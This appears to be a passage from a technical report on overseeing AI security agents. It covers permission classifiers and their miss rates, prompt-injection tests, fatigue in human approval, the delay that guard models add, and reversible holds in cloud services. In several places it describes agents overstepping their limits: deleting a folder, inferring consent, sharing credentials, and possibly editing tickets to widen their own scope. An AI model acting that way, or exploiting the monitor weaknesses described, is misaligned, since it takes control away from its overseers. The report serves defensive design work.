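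The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses. A standard 95% confidence interval for nine misses in 52 cases is about 9% to 30%. The set also excludes any overreach that neither the employees nor the reviewers noticed. The results are for an earlier version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since given a new underlying model and more information.

Later tests suggest that auto mode improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The overall miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the part of the retest that used attacks Anthropic had never had access to, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

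Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the check turned off, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models. OpenAI's auto-review made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about such attacks, wants more independent confirmation before he believes the problem is solved.

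### How well people do the same job

Anthropic built auto mode because Claude Code users accept nearly all permission prompts (97%, according to the company). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high rate is reasonable, but it also suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them.

A research company hired 1,053 testers to work in a specially built environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The researchers recorded whether each tester approved the command and compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

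The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have let through, so adding human review to auto mode would have made almost no difference for these commands.

The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. If the security agent's 300 daily changes all needed approval, an analyst would reach the fiftieth prompt after four hours.

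The study is large and its design is simple, but Anthropic was testing its own product, on coding tasks. The testers were not security analysts and had nothing of their own at risk. An analyst who knows the network might recognise that a command would disconnect its only DNS server, but an analyst in the middle of an attack has less time to read than a paid tester does. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused, so the study compares only misses.

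Figures from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People review actions better when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A security agent could present a containment plan that lists each exact command, and the gateway could store a hash of each one. The analyst would then make one careful decision instead of twelve quick ones.

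Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the study if such changes are rare and the reviewer takes the time to understand each one. A person who has to approve every routine command is probably a much worse safeguard.

### Why security work is harder

Auto mode's block rules would stop much of a security agent's ordinary work. A coding agent that searches a machine for exposed passwords is suspicious, but an incident responder does this to find out what an intruder could have taken. Penetration testing has the same problem, as the port sweep during ExploitGym showed.

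Snowflake's *When software starts taking actions* shows how much this matters. The data company built a detector that looks for dangerous activity across whole agent sessions, and its staff then reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |
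| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |

Even if all the unresolved cases had been harmful, the detector would have been right about only 8% of the sessions it flagged. Many of the false alarms came from security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique used nor the model's confidence could replace knowing the context.

The detector didn't block anything, so these false alarms interrupted nobody. The review gives no miss rate, because the staff looked only at sessions the detector had flagged. Snowflake says the figures don't measure the product's accuracy in use. They still suggest that a company shouldn't copy a false-block rate from coding work into a plan for a security agent.

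A low false-block rate can also mislead, because harmful actions are so rare. Take the agent with 300 changes a day and suppose that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. With auto mode's rates of 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses, an average day has:

- 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.249 correct blocks
- 299.7 × 0.004 = 1.199 false blocks

The share of blocks that are correct is then:

0.249 ÷ (0.249 + 1.199) ≈ 17%

About one in six blocks is correct. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The harmful share and the 2% false-block rate are invented throughout.

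| Case | Blocks per day | Correct blocks | Harmful actions missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's rates, 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1.4 | 1 in 6 | 1.5 |
| First stage alone | 25.8 | 1 in 92 | 0.6 |
| False blocks rise to 2% | 6.2 | 1 in 25 | 1.5 |
| Only 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1.2 | 1 in 49 | 0.15 |

A check with one correct block in six may still be worth having, since it costs little more than one false block a day. The danger lies in what people learn from it. An analyst who reviews the blocks and finds that most are mistakes will start to lift them by habit. Suppose the analyst could override every block and refused only 13.6% of the harmful commands, like the testers. The check and the analyst together would then stop:

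0.83 × 0.136 ≈ 11%

The check alone would have stopped 83%. An analyst who knows that a check has blocked an action will probably read more carefully than the testers did, so the real loss should be smaller. Even so, a company should make it harder to overturn a block on an irreversible action than to answer an ordinary prompt.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by false blocks may disable the check or grant the agent broader permissions. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with permission prompts turned off.

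### What a ticket, a target list and a scope add

The check needs evidence of permission that doesn't come from the command or the agent. Snowflake now plans to give its detector information about ownership, authorisation and the requested scope as primary evidence. Most security teams already have much of this information in a ticket, which describes a job and who asked for it.

The information has to be in a form that software can use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a check whose rules included an allowlist of permitted recipients. The check raised false alarms in 22 test runs. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient only in ordinary prose, which the allowlist didn't use. Auto mode has the opposite problem, since it interprets prose and sometimes infers consent that the user never gave. A list of exact targets avoids both errors.

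For the incident on the file server, the ticket might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Job | Suspected credential theft on the file server |
| Requested by | The analyst on duty |
| Targets | One user account, the unfamiliar machine and the file server |
| Allowed | Search the logs, end the account's sessions, reset its password, isolate the unfamiliar machine |
| Needs approval | Anything that deletes data or interrupts the file server |
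| Valid until | 06:00 |

With this ticket, a fixed rule can allow the password reset immediately because both the action and the account are listed. The rule blocks the agent from resetting an administrator's password, even though the command is almost identical. It also holds the deletion of the accounts department's folder for approval, whatever the agent believes about the folder.

A penetration test needs a stricter list, with exact addresses, the permitted methods and an end date. The check should compare addresses rather than names, since names can be almost identical. It should also look up the address for a name immediately before the call, because the name can point to a different machine from one day to the next.

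Tickets can also raise the base rate of harmful actions among those the classifier checks. Suppose that fixed rules approve 250 of the 300 daily changes because they match a ticket exactly, and that all the harmful actions are among the other 50. The classifier then makes about 0.2 false blocks a day and still makes 0.249 correct ones, so more than half of its blocks are correct. This assumption is optimistic, because an analyst may list the wrong server, or a permitted restart may turn out to be a bad idea. As Podala Narasimha notes, a policy can't determine whether an allowed action is wise.

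The agent must not be able to write or change the ticket, or it could grant itself permission by adding an out-of-scope server to the target list. The check should read that list from a system the agent cannot edit, and requests to extend the scope should go to the person who set it.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* suggests testing whether the check uses this information by changing only the permission and keeping the operation the same. A company can send the same network scan through its check twice, first with the server on the target list and then without it. If the result is the same both times, the check is evaluating the command without using the ticket.

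## Measuring the delay that the check adds

A check that reads a ticket, asks the backup system about a folder and then consults a model takes longer than one that compares a command with a list. A company that wants to know how much this matters has three delays to measure:

- delay per call, the time between the agent's request and the check's answer
- delay per task, the extra time the agent needs to finish a whole job, including calls it repeats after a false block
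- delay to containment, the extra time between an alert and the moment the attack can no longer spread

The delay from a single check, the delay to containment and the delay to the whole task can differ widely. Suppose the agent makes 12 lookups, one after another, before it isolates a machine, and every call waits 3 seconds for its check. The 13 checks, including the one on the isolation command, delay the isolation by 39 seconds. If the company exempts the lookups, the delay falls to 3 seconds. Checks during the hour of cleanup that follows make the task longer but don't delay containment.

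### What researchers have measured

The delay per call is the easiest to measure. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small language model to check every tool call before it runs. Each check took 0.6 seconds on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, banking and travel bookings. The average task had 4.22 calls, so the checks took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total task time.

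An older model in the same test, ShieldAgent-THU, took 0.9 seconds per call but 5.25 seconds per task, because the agent made 5.86 calls instead of 4.22. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the extra calls, but some may have been retries after false blocks, which would mean that false blocks add to the delay. ShieldAgent-THU wrongly flagged more than half of the safe actions in another of their tests, and an agent often tries again after a block.

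A check takes longer if it has to write an explanation. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that allows an action, refuses it or refers it to a person, and gives a reason each time. Over 277 steps from 50 test cases, the model took 1.57 seconds per step on a single graphics processor. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds to produce each step, so the check made each step about 42% longer. LlamaGuard-3-8B took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it answers only "safe" or "unsafe". If an analyst then reviews the action, they have to work out the problem from the session record, which would usually take far longer than the 1.4 seconds saved.

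*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) checks most actions without a language model. It first uses a conventional classifier to compare an action with the agent's earlier legitimate work, then consults a list of known values from trusted sources. Together, these two steps take less than a hundredth of a second per task. A language model decides the remaining cases, which made up 3.1% of actions and took 1.2 seconds each on average. A typical task contained two actions, so the average delay was about 0.07 seconds per task.

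The check in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) works below the level of tool calls. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, so it can stop a harmful action hidden inside a harmless-looking tool. In coding tasks without an attack, the check made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. Fixed rules and stored earlier decisions handled nearly all of them, and only 7.8 per task needed a model, which took 3.3 seconds for each. Using the model for every decision would have taken more than 25 hours per task.

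Even with the shortcuts, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. The model's decisions account for only about 26 of the 48 extra seconds. The rest may come from the interception itself, or from the agent working differently after a refusal.

The same experiments included AgentSentinel, a monitor that examines events just after they happen and stops the responsible program if one looks harmful. Even though it checks events afterward, it lengthened tasks by 356% and made 63.7 model calls per task. In 24 of 340 attacks, it stopped the program only after all the damage was done, and in 37 more it prevented only part of the damage. One malicious tool deleted a system file of password hashes with a single system call, and AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion only after the file was gone.

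*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) turns the user's request into a set of permissions at the start of a task. Ordinary software can then check most calls, and a model reviews only those the permissions don't cover. On 200 AgentDojo cases, this raised the average task time from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times the baseline. CaMeL, a stricter design in which one model plans the work and a separate, isolated model reads untrusted content, took 81.7 seconds, or 12.95 times the baseline.

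In another test, Li and colleagues compared their design, ToolFence, with a model that judges every call. Judging every call made tasks 3.6 times as long, while ToolFence made them 1.8 times as long. Without the model's reviews during the task, ToolFence still made tasks 1.5 times as long. Much of this remaining delay probably comes from writing the permissions at the start, which holds up a security agent's first containment action. A company could reduce this delay by writing permissions for common kinds of incident in advance.

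| Check | Test | Delay per decision | Delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | AgentDojo, every call checked | 0.6 s | 2.53 s |
| Safety Sentry | 277 steps by a GPT-5.5 agent | 1.57 s | about 8.7 s, at 5.5 steps per case |
| Agent-Sentry | Recorded runs of seven agents | 1.2 s for 3.1% of actions, almost nothing for the rest | 0.07 s |
| AgentBouncer | 85 coding tasks | 3.3 s for 7.8 system calls per task, far less for the rest | about 48 s |
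| ToolFence | 200 AgentDojo cases | Varies with the need for a model review | about 4 s |

### Why these figures can't be ranked

The delays in the table depend on the test as well as the design, so they aren't a reliable way to rank designs. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds per task in Li and colleagues' test but 26.6 seconds in Sequeira and Iqbal's, a threefold difference that came from the teams' different tasks and set-ups.

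Percentages are even less reliable, because they depend on how fast the agent is. StepGuard added 2.53 seconds to tasks that took about 35 seconds each, an increase of 7.24%. Li and colleagues also used AgentDojo, but their agent needed only 6.31 seconds per task without a check, so the same delay would be a 40% increase. As agents get faster, the same check will add a larger percentage to the task time.

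The tests also differ in whether a decision concerns a tool call, an action that changes something, or one of thousands of system calls inside a single tool call. A check that ignores lookups will add less delay per task than one that covers them.

None of these tests was run in a live security operations centre (SOC). The agents did office work, shopping and coding, and nobody measured the time from an alert to containment. The delay in a SOC could easily be longer. Alerts and logs can be long, which gives a model more to read before it answers. A new kind of attack also calls for commands that the agent has rarely used, so stored decisions help less. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's store of earlier decisions, tasks took 2.4 times as long as normal, up from 1.8 times. A large incident may also leave many agents waiting for the same model at once.

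A company can get a more useful figure by replaying one of its own past incidents with the check on and then off, and comparing when the isolation takes effect. It needs to do this several times because an agent may choose different steps each time.

### The average delay of a staged check

Agent-Sentry, AgentBouncer and ToolFence all save time by deciding easy cases quickly and sending only the rest to a slower stage. Anthropic's auto mode does the same, using one model for both stages.

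Let *d*₁ be the time that the fast stage takes, *d*₂ the time that the slow stage takes, and *f* the share of calls sent to the slow stage. Every call waits for the fast stage, so *n* calls spend *n* × *d*₁ there. The slow stage receives *f* × *n* of them and spends *f* × *n* × *d*₂. Dividing the total by *n* gives the mean delay per call:

*d*₁ + *f* × *d*₂

Suppose the fast stage takes 0.3 seconds and the slow stage 3 seconds. For *f*, take 8.5%, the share of real calls that auto mode's first stage blocked. The mean delay is:

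0.3 + 0.085 × 3 = 0.555 seconds

For the security agent's 300 daily changes, this comes to 166.5 seconds, or just under 3 minutes a day. A 3-second check on all 2,000 of its calls would take 100 minutes.

Most of that difference comes from leaving out the lookups. A 3-second check on only the 300 changes would add 15 minutes, and the staged design cuts that to under 3. A company should therefore decide which calls need checking before it tries to make the check faster. Lookups that send a request outside the company still need a check.

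The value of *f* depends on the agent's work and on the quality of the fast stage. The next table keeps the same two times and uses shares from auto mode and from Sequeira and Iqbal's tests. Sequeira and Iqbal also tried handwritten rules in place of the trained classifier.

| Fast stage | Share sent on (*f*) | Mean delay per call | Delay for 300 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's trained classifier, all agents | 3.1% | 0.39 s | 2.0 min |
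| Auto mode's first stage | 8.5% | 0.56 s | 2.8 min |
| Agent-Sentry's trained classifier, shopping agent | 15.0% | 0.75 s | 3.8 min |
| Agent-Sentry's handwritten rules, all agents | 31.0% | 1.23 s | 6.2 min |
| Agent-Sentry's handwritten rules, agent working on GitHub | 53.2% | 1.90 s | 9.5 min |

Even a poor fast stage can save time. The staged check is faster on average than the slow stage alone when *d*₁ + *f* × *d*₂ is less than *d*₂, that is, when *f* is below 1 − *d*₁/*d*₂. With these times, *f* must be below 90%.

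The 0.555-second delay is an average. With *f* at 8.5%, more than nine calls in ten wait 0.3 seconds and the rest wait 3.3. Containment commands are quite likely to be among the slow ones, because disabling an account or cutting off a server looks much like sabotage. A company estimating the delay to an urgent isolation should therefore assume 3.3 seconds, which adds only about a sixth to the 21 seconds that Blackpoint claims for its fastest containment.

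Adding a person changes the calculation far more. If a share *g* of all calls also goes to someone who takes *d*₃ to answer, the mean delay becomes:

*d*₁ + *f* × *d*₂ + *g* × *d*₃

Suppose the check sends one call in 250 to an analyst, who takes ten minutes to answer. That adds 2.4 seconds to the mean delay, more than four times as much as the two automated stages combined. Making the model faster would hardly help, so it would be better to send the analyst fewer questions or get answers sooner.

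### Human approval as a queue

The delay includes the time an analyst needs to read a request and any time the request waits behind others. Such a wait is particularly likely if one analyst answers for several agents.

Suppose one reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour, so a decision takes two minutes on average. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per hour, the mean time from a request to its decision is:

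1 ÷ (30 − *a*) hours

This is a standard result from queueing theory, and it includes the wait and the two minutes of reading. Under the same assumptions, 95% of requests get an answer within about three times the mean time.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | 95% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 (all 300 changes, evenly spread over a day) | 42% | 3.4 min | 10 min |
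| 24 | 80% | 10 min | 30 min |
| 28 | 93% | 30 min | 90 min |

Going from 24 to 28 requests an hour increases the work by a sixth but triples the delay. Requests arrive in clumps by chance, and a reviewer who is busy 93% of the time has little time to clear one clump before the next comes. An organisation that plans to keep its reviewer nearly always busy will therefore get slow approvals, even if the reviewer can keep up on average.

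The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer is always on duty and takes them in order. It also assumes that decision times follow a particular distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. It doesn't apply if requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, because the queue then keeps growing.

An incident breaks nearly all of these assumptions. Suppose an attack makes the company's agents send 40 requests in ten minutes, a rate of 240 an hour and eight times what the reviewer can handle. The reviewer needs 80 minutes to work through them, so if the last request arrives at the end of the ten minutes, it waits 70 minutes for an answer. A model that takes 3 seconds per request would keep up if the requests came evenly, since one would arrive every 15 seconds.

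Even 80 minutes is optimistic. The requests in an incident are connected, so the reviewer may have to understand the whole attack before answering any of them. The reviewer may also be investigating the attack. Reading less carefully would shorten the queue but make the approvals less valuable.

If containment requests could jump the queue, a single isolation request would wait only for the decision already in progress, which takes another two minutes on average under the formula's assumptions. Its own decision would take two more minutes, so the answer would come after about four minutes, however long the queue is. This works only while urgent requests are rare. If the agents mark 20 of the 40 requests as urgent, the last of those could still wait more than half an hour.

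Grouping requests also shortens the review. If the 40 commands belong to five containment plans and the reviewer spends five minutes on each plan, it takes 25 minutes instead of 80.

### How fast attackers move

Whether four minutes or thirty is too long depends on the attacker. The 2026 reports from companies that investigate break-ins give several figures, but these measure different parts of an attack.

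A common measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time between first access and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one CrowdStrike case, the intruder began taking data within four minutes of getting in. Because the 29 minutes is an average rather than a median, a few slow intrusions could have pulled it well above the typical time.

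Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) measures the time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group, which may go on to install ransomware. The median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the groups now organise their work differently. The people who break in increasingly install the second group's malware during the first infection, so there is hardly anything left to hand over. The second group may still need hours to reach what it wants, so the drop doesn't show that whole attacks have sped up by the same factor.

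Because the hand-off is short, an approval queue that ranks isolation requests by the severity of the original alert could put an urgent request last. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, warns that minor alerts can quickly become major compromises. An infection from a malicious advertisement may look trivial even when ransomware criminals already have access.

Other intruders are slow. The median dwell time reported by Mandiant, which is the time an intruder spends on a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. Long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers account for much of the rise.

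CrowdStrike and Google Cloud both sell security products and services, and the fastest attacks are their strongest sales argument. Their figures also come only from intrusions they observed or investigated, which may not resemble the attacks on any particular company. The figures are still better guidance than a guess, as long as planners don't treat the 27-second record as typical.

### When waiting defeats containment

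These figures make a rough estimate possible. Suppose an intruder is still on one machine when the agent asks to isolate it, and that breakout times average 29 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a breakout in the next minute never changes. The chance that the intruder spreads during a wait of *w* minutes is then:

1 − e^(−w/29)

The distribution is an assumption, since its shape can't be determined from an average and a record. The last column below is based on the assumption that the intruder is also copying data over a 1 gigabit per second connection, as in the earlier example of the leaked archive.

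| Wait before isolation | Chance that the intruder spreads first | Data copied meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 s, the mean for the staged check | 0.03% | 0.07 GB |
| 3.3 s, both automated stages | 0.2% | 0.4 GB |
| 4 min, approval with priority | 13% | 30 GB |
| 10 min, approval at 24 requests an hour | 29% | 75 GB |
| 30 min, approval at 28 requests an hour | 64% | 225 GB |

The delay from an automated check therefore matters very little, even for the most urgent action. The check takes 3.3 seconds, only an eighth of the 27-second breakout time, though in principle that could still be enough to let the intruder spread before the action takes effect. The alert itself will often take longer than 27 seconds to arrive, in which case the intruder has already spread and the check makes no difference.

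Human approval does the most harm when detection has worked well, because a slow approval can use up the time that fast detection saved. Suppose an alert arrives 5 minutes after the break-in and the agent investigates for one minute. An intruder with the average breakout time needs another 23 minutes to break out. Isolation would succeed if it happened immediately or after a four-minute approval, but a 30-minute approval would come too late.

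Data theft leaves even less time for a check. A 5 GB archive takes 40 seconds to copy at this speed, so the thief gets about 8% of it during a 3.3-second check and all of it during a four-minute approval. If the thief is copying terabytes, a response that takes four minutes to approve still saves most of the data.

If an intruder has been on the network for 14 days, a ten-minute wait for an analyst adds only 0.05% to that time. Waiting is usually sensible in this case, especially if isolating the wrong server would interrupt important work. But at the time of the alert, the agent may not be able to determine how long the intruder has been there or what they will do next. A spy who has been quiet for two weeks may have started copying files a minute ago. Signs that an intruder is copying files or moving between machines are a better reason for urgency than a guess about the type of attacker.

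Delay also matters much less once the attack is contained. On the file server, the agent locked the thief out of the stolen account before it proposed to delete the folder. Unless the thief had another way in, the deletion could have waited until an analyst arrived in the morning without helping the thief.

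## Replacing irreversible actions with reversible ones

Instead of deleting the folder at 02:14 or waiting for an analyst, the agent on the file server could have moved it to a place that only analysts can open. If a thief had gathered the files there to steal them, the thief would have lost access immediately. Since the folder held the month-end accounts, an analyst could have restored it within minutes when the accountant asked about it at 09:30. The audit of the agent's action would have come just as late, but the company would still have had its accounts.

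Many other actions can be changed so that the damage can still be repaired after a late audit. The usual method is a hold, a waiting period during which someone can still cancel or reverse a requested change. On the file server, a separate program could delete moved folders after 30 days, using an account the agent can't access. To free space on a full disk, the agent has to move the folder to a different disk.

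The hold has to last longer than the audit and the repair together:

hold > detection delay + response delay + time to restore

The overnight audit on the file server took 7 hours and 36 minutes, so a one-week hold would be ample. But nobody noticed the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal for 44 to 74 days, so a 30-day hold starting on the day of the intrusion would have ended at least two weeks too early. People often notice a deletion sooner because they miss the item, but this depends on how often they use it. If a program uses a key only for the annual accounts, even 90 days may be too short.

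### The holds that cloud providers offer

Cloud providers already hold many deletions, but they differ in who can end the hold early.

AWS waits 7 to 30 days before it deletes an encryption key, and 30 is the default. The key doesn't work during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Nobody can skip the wait, but whoever schedules the deletion chooses how long it lasts, so a fixed rule should prevent the agent from choosing 7 days. AWS suggests that customers who aren't sure whether to delete a key disable it instead, which sets no deadline for changing their minds.

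A customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait, but a silent alarm doesn't prove that nobody needs the key. Many AWS services encrypt their data with a second key and use the main key only to decrypt that second key. A service that has already done this can keep working until it needs the main key again, perhaps after a restart weeks later. AWS also can't detect when outsiders encrypt messages with the public half of a key pair, and nobody can read those messages once AWS has deleted the private half.

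AWS's *delete-secret* command applies the same wait of 7 to 30 days to passwords and other secrets, but it has an option that skips the wait. Using that option requires the same permission as an ordinary deletion, so an agent that can delete a secret can also do so immediately and irreversibly. The gateway should refuse any request that includes this option.

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and secrets, requires separate permissions to delete an item and to purge it. The vault keeps deleted items for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default, unless someone purges them sooner. A company can therefore let its agent delete items but not purge them. It can also turn on purge protection, which is off by default. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains that nobody, including Microsoft, can then purge an item before the retention period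 ends.

Accounts have weaker protection. According to Microsoft's *Restore or remove a recently deleted user*, a deleted account stays suspended for 30 days, and an administrator can restore it with all its properties. But the User Administrator role allows both restoring users and permanently deleting them, so an agent with that role can delete an account and then permanently remove it before the 30 days are up. Deleted cloud security groups can also be restored for 30 days, but Microsoft offers no such period for distribution groups, which are mailing lists.

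A retention lock protects a file before anyone tries to delete it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked version of a file before the lock expires, not even the root user, who otherwise has full access to the account. The only way to delete it sooner is to delete the whole AWS account. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can remove the lock. By default, AWS's web console sends the instruction to bypass the lock, so an administrator with this permission may delete a file without noticing it was locked.

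| Item | Length of the hold | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption key | 7 to 30 days | Nobody |
| AWS secret | 7 to 30 days | Anyone who can delete the secret |
| Azure key or secret | 7 to 90 days | The subscription owner or anyone with purge permission, but nobody if purge protection is on |
| Microsoft Entra user account | 30 days | An administrator who can delete users |
| AWS file, governance mode | Set by the customer | Anyone with the bypass permission |
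| AWS file, compliance mode | Set by the customer | Nobody, short of deleting the AWS account |

If an agent has permission to purge data that is on hold, it can still delete that data permanently. The company should therefore take purge and bypass permissions away from the agent and give them to an account that the agent can't reach. Compliance mode avoids the problem because no account can delete locked data before the lock expires, but this also applies to data locked by mistake. If the agent stores a customer's data under a ten-year lock, the company can't delete it during that time, even if the customer asks.

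Restoring an item may also fail to restore everything that was deleted with it. When a customer deletes a key vault, Azure also deletes the vault's role assignments, which determine who may use it. Recovering the vault doesn't bring them back, so programs may remain locked out until an administrator recreates the assignments. A company should save a copy of the assignments before it lets an agent delete a vault.

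### Disabling and replacing credentials

During an incident, an agent should disable an account or key and leave deletion for later. Disabling shuts out the attacker just as well, and an administrator can reverse it. Deletion may even be less effective. If a company synchronises accounts from its own directory to Microsoft's cloud, the next synchronisation may restore an account that the agent deleted only in the cloud. The agent would have to disable the account in the company's own directory.

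A hold protects the credential but not the services that depend on it. A key awaiting deletion is as useless to the payroll system as a deleted one. To replace a working key without an outage, the agent can go through these steps:

1. Create the new key while the old one still works.
2. Install the new key in every known place.
3. Run a real job with it, such as a small payment.
4. Search the logs for programs that still use the old key, for at least one full cycle of work.
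5. Disable the old key, and delete it only after a further hold.

For payroll, a full cycle is a month. A program missing from the list will probably show up in the logs during that time. If one appears only after step 5, an administrator can re-enable the old key while somebody updates the program.

A stolen key can't be left active for a month. If a thief is using it to copy data over the 1 gigabit connection from the earlier examples, each hour of overlap gives the thief another 450 GB. The agent should disable the old key first and install the new one afterwards, even if payroll stops for a while. Some services can instead restrict the old key to the payroll server's address, but this doesn't help if the thief is operating from that server.

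The agent should treat a key as stolen if it has appeared anywhere outsiders could read it. Proof of misuse may come too late. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were sharing working credentials within 26 minutes of first reaching confidential data.

### Copying evidence before wiping a machine

Copying a machine's memory and disk before a reboot or reimage gives an intruder time to spread. The next table shows the estimated risk, based on illustrative memory and disk sizes, a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and the previous section's formula for an intruder who takes 29 minutes on average to spread.

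| What the agent copies | Size | Time | Chance that the intruder spreads first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop's memory | 16 GB | 2 min | 7% |
| A server's memory | 64 GB | 9 min | 25% |
| A server's disk | 1 TB | 2 h 13 min | 99% |

Nobody should leave a machine connected for two hours to copy its disk. Isolation normally leaves both the disk and the memory intact, so for most machines the agent can follow this order:

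1. Isolate the machine, but keep its link to the security console.
2. Copy the memory over that link.
3. Copy the disk, or remove it and keep it.
4. Check that the copies open, and store them under a retention lock.
5. Reboot or reimage the machine.

The main exception is a machine where the intruder may have left a dead man's switch to wipe the traces. An analyst then has to choose between a 25% risk of spread and possibly losing the contents of memory. If the machine is a virtual machine on the company's own hardware, the host can often save the memory from outside in much less time.

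Memory copies contain passwords and private documents, so few people should have access to them. The agent that made a copy doesn't need to read or delete it afterwards.

The company needs to lock its logs before an incident starts. It can send them to storage in compliance mode, with a retention period longer than its slowest audit. For files that belong to an investigation, AWS also offers an event hold, which keeps them locked until someone releases the hold and for a set time afterward, such as a year. A legal hold has no end date, but anyone with permission to set one can also remove it, so the agent shouldn't have that permission.

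AWS responds to an ordinary deletion of a locked file with a success message, but it only hides the file behind a marker and keeps the locked version. An agent may then report in good faith that it deleted a log, and an auditor who looked quickly at the folder would see what appears to be a deletion.

### Lowering defences briefly and on few machines

If an agent has to add an exclusion to the protection software, the exclusion should cover one file or folder, apply to as few machines as possible and expire by itself. Renewing an exclusion every day is a nuisance, but a forgotten exclusion with no expiry can stay in place for years. If the software has no expiry setting, a scheduled job can remove the exclusion and scan the file or folder. The agent must not be able to cancel that job.

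Suppose that an attempt which the exclusion would let through reaches each machine once every 1,000 hours on average. If the agent excludes a folder on 500 machines for a day, the company should expect:

500 × 24 ÷ 1,000 = 12 attempts

At an invented rate of 0.001 attempts per machine per hour, the expected number of attempts for three machines over two hours is 0.006, so the chance of at least one is about 0.6%. The expected number rises in proportion to both the number of machines and the time.

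A change that strengthens a defence can also do harm if it reaches every machine at once. CrowdStrike's protection software for Windows receives frequent updates to its detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that an update released at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, crashed the machines it reached. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates, it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

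CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of the new rules compared 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because their rules accepted anything in the 21st place, as did the rules used in testing. The program that validated updates was also written for 21 values. An agent that relies on a validator and a record of past successes could make the same kind of mistake.

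CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it didn't do this with detection rules. It has since started releasing those in stages too. An update goes first to a small group of machines, and CrowdStrike collects data from them for a while before either extending the update to a larger group or rolling it back. If it had sent the faulty update to one in a thousand of the affected machines and waited, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

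The rollback also failed on some of the machines that most needed it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) describes machines that kept crashing and couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start such a machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but the repairs took days. On July 29, it reported that the number of connected Windows machines was about 99% of what it had been before the update, which is close to normal because the number usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

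A rollback shouldn't depend on anything that the change might break. If an agent changes a server's firewall, it may cut off its own connection and be unable to undo the change. Before making the change, the agent can set a timer on the server that restores the old rules after ten minutes unless someone confirms the new ones.

During an attack, staging a change leaves the last machines to receive it unprotected for longer. Staging also reveals only problems that somebody can notice. A crash on three test machines is obvious within minutes, but an exclusion that lets malware through may cause no visible trouble. In that case, starting with a small group limits the damage but doesn't show whether the change is safe.

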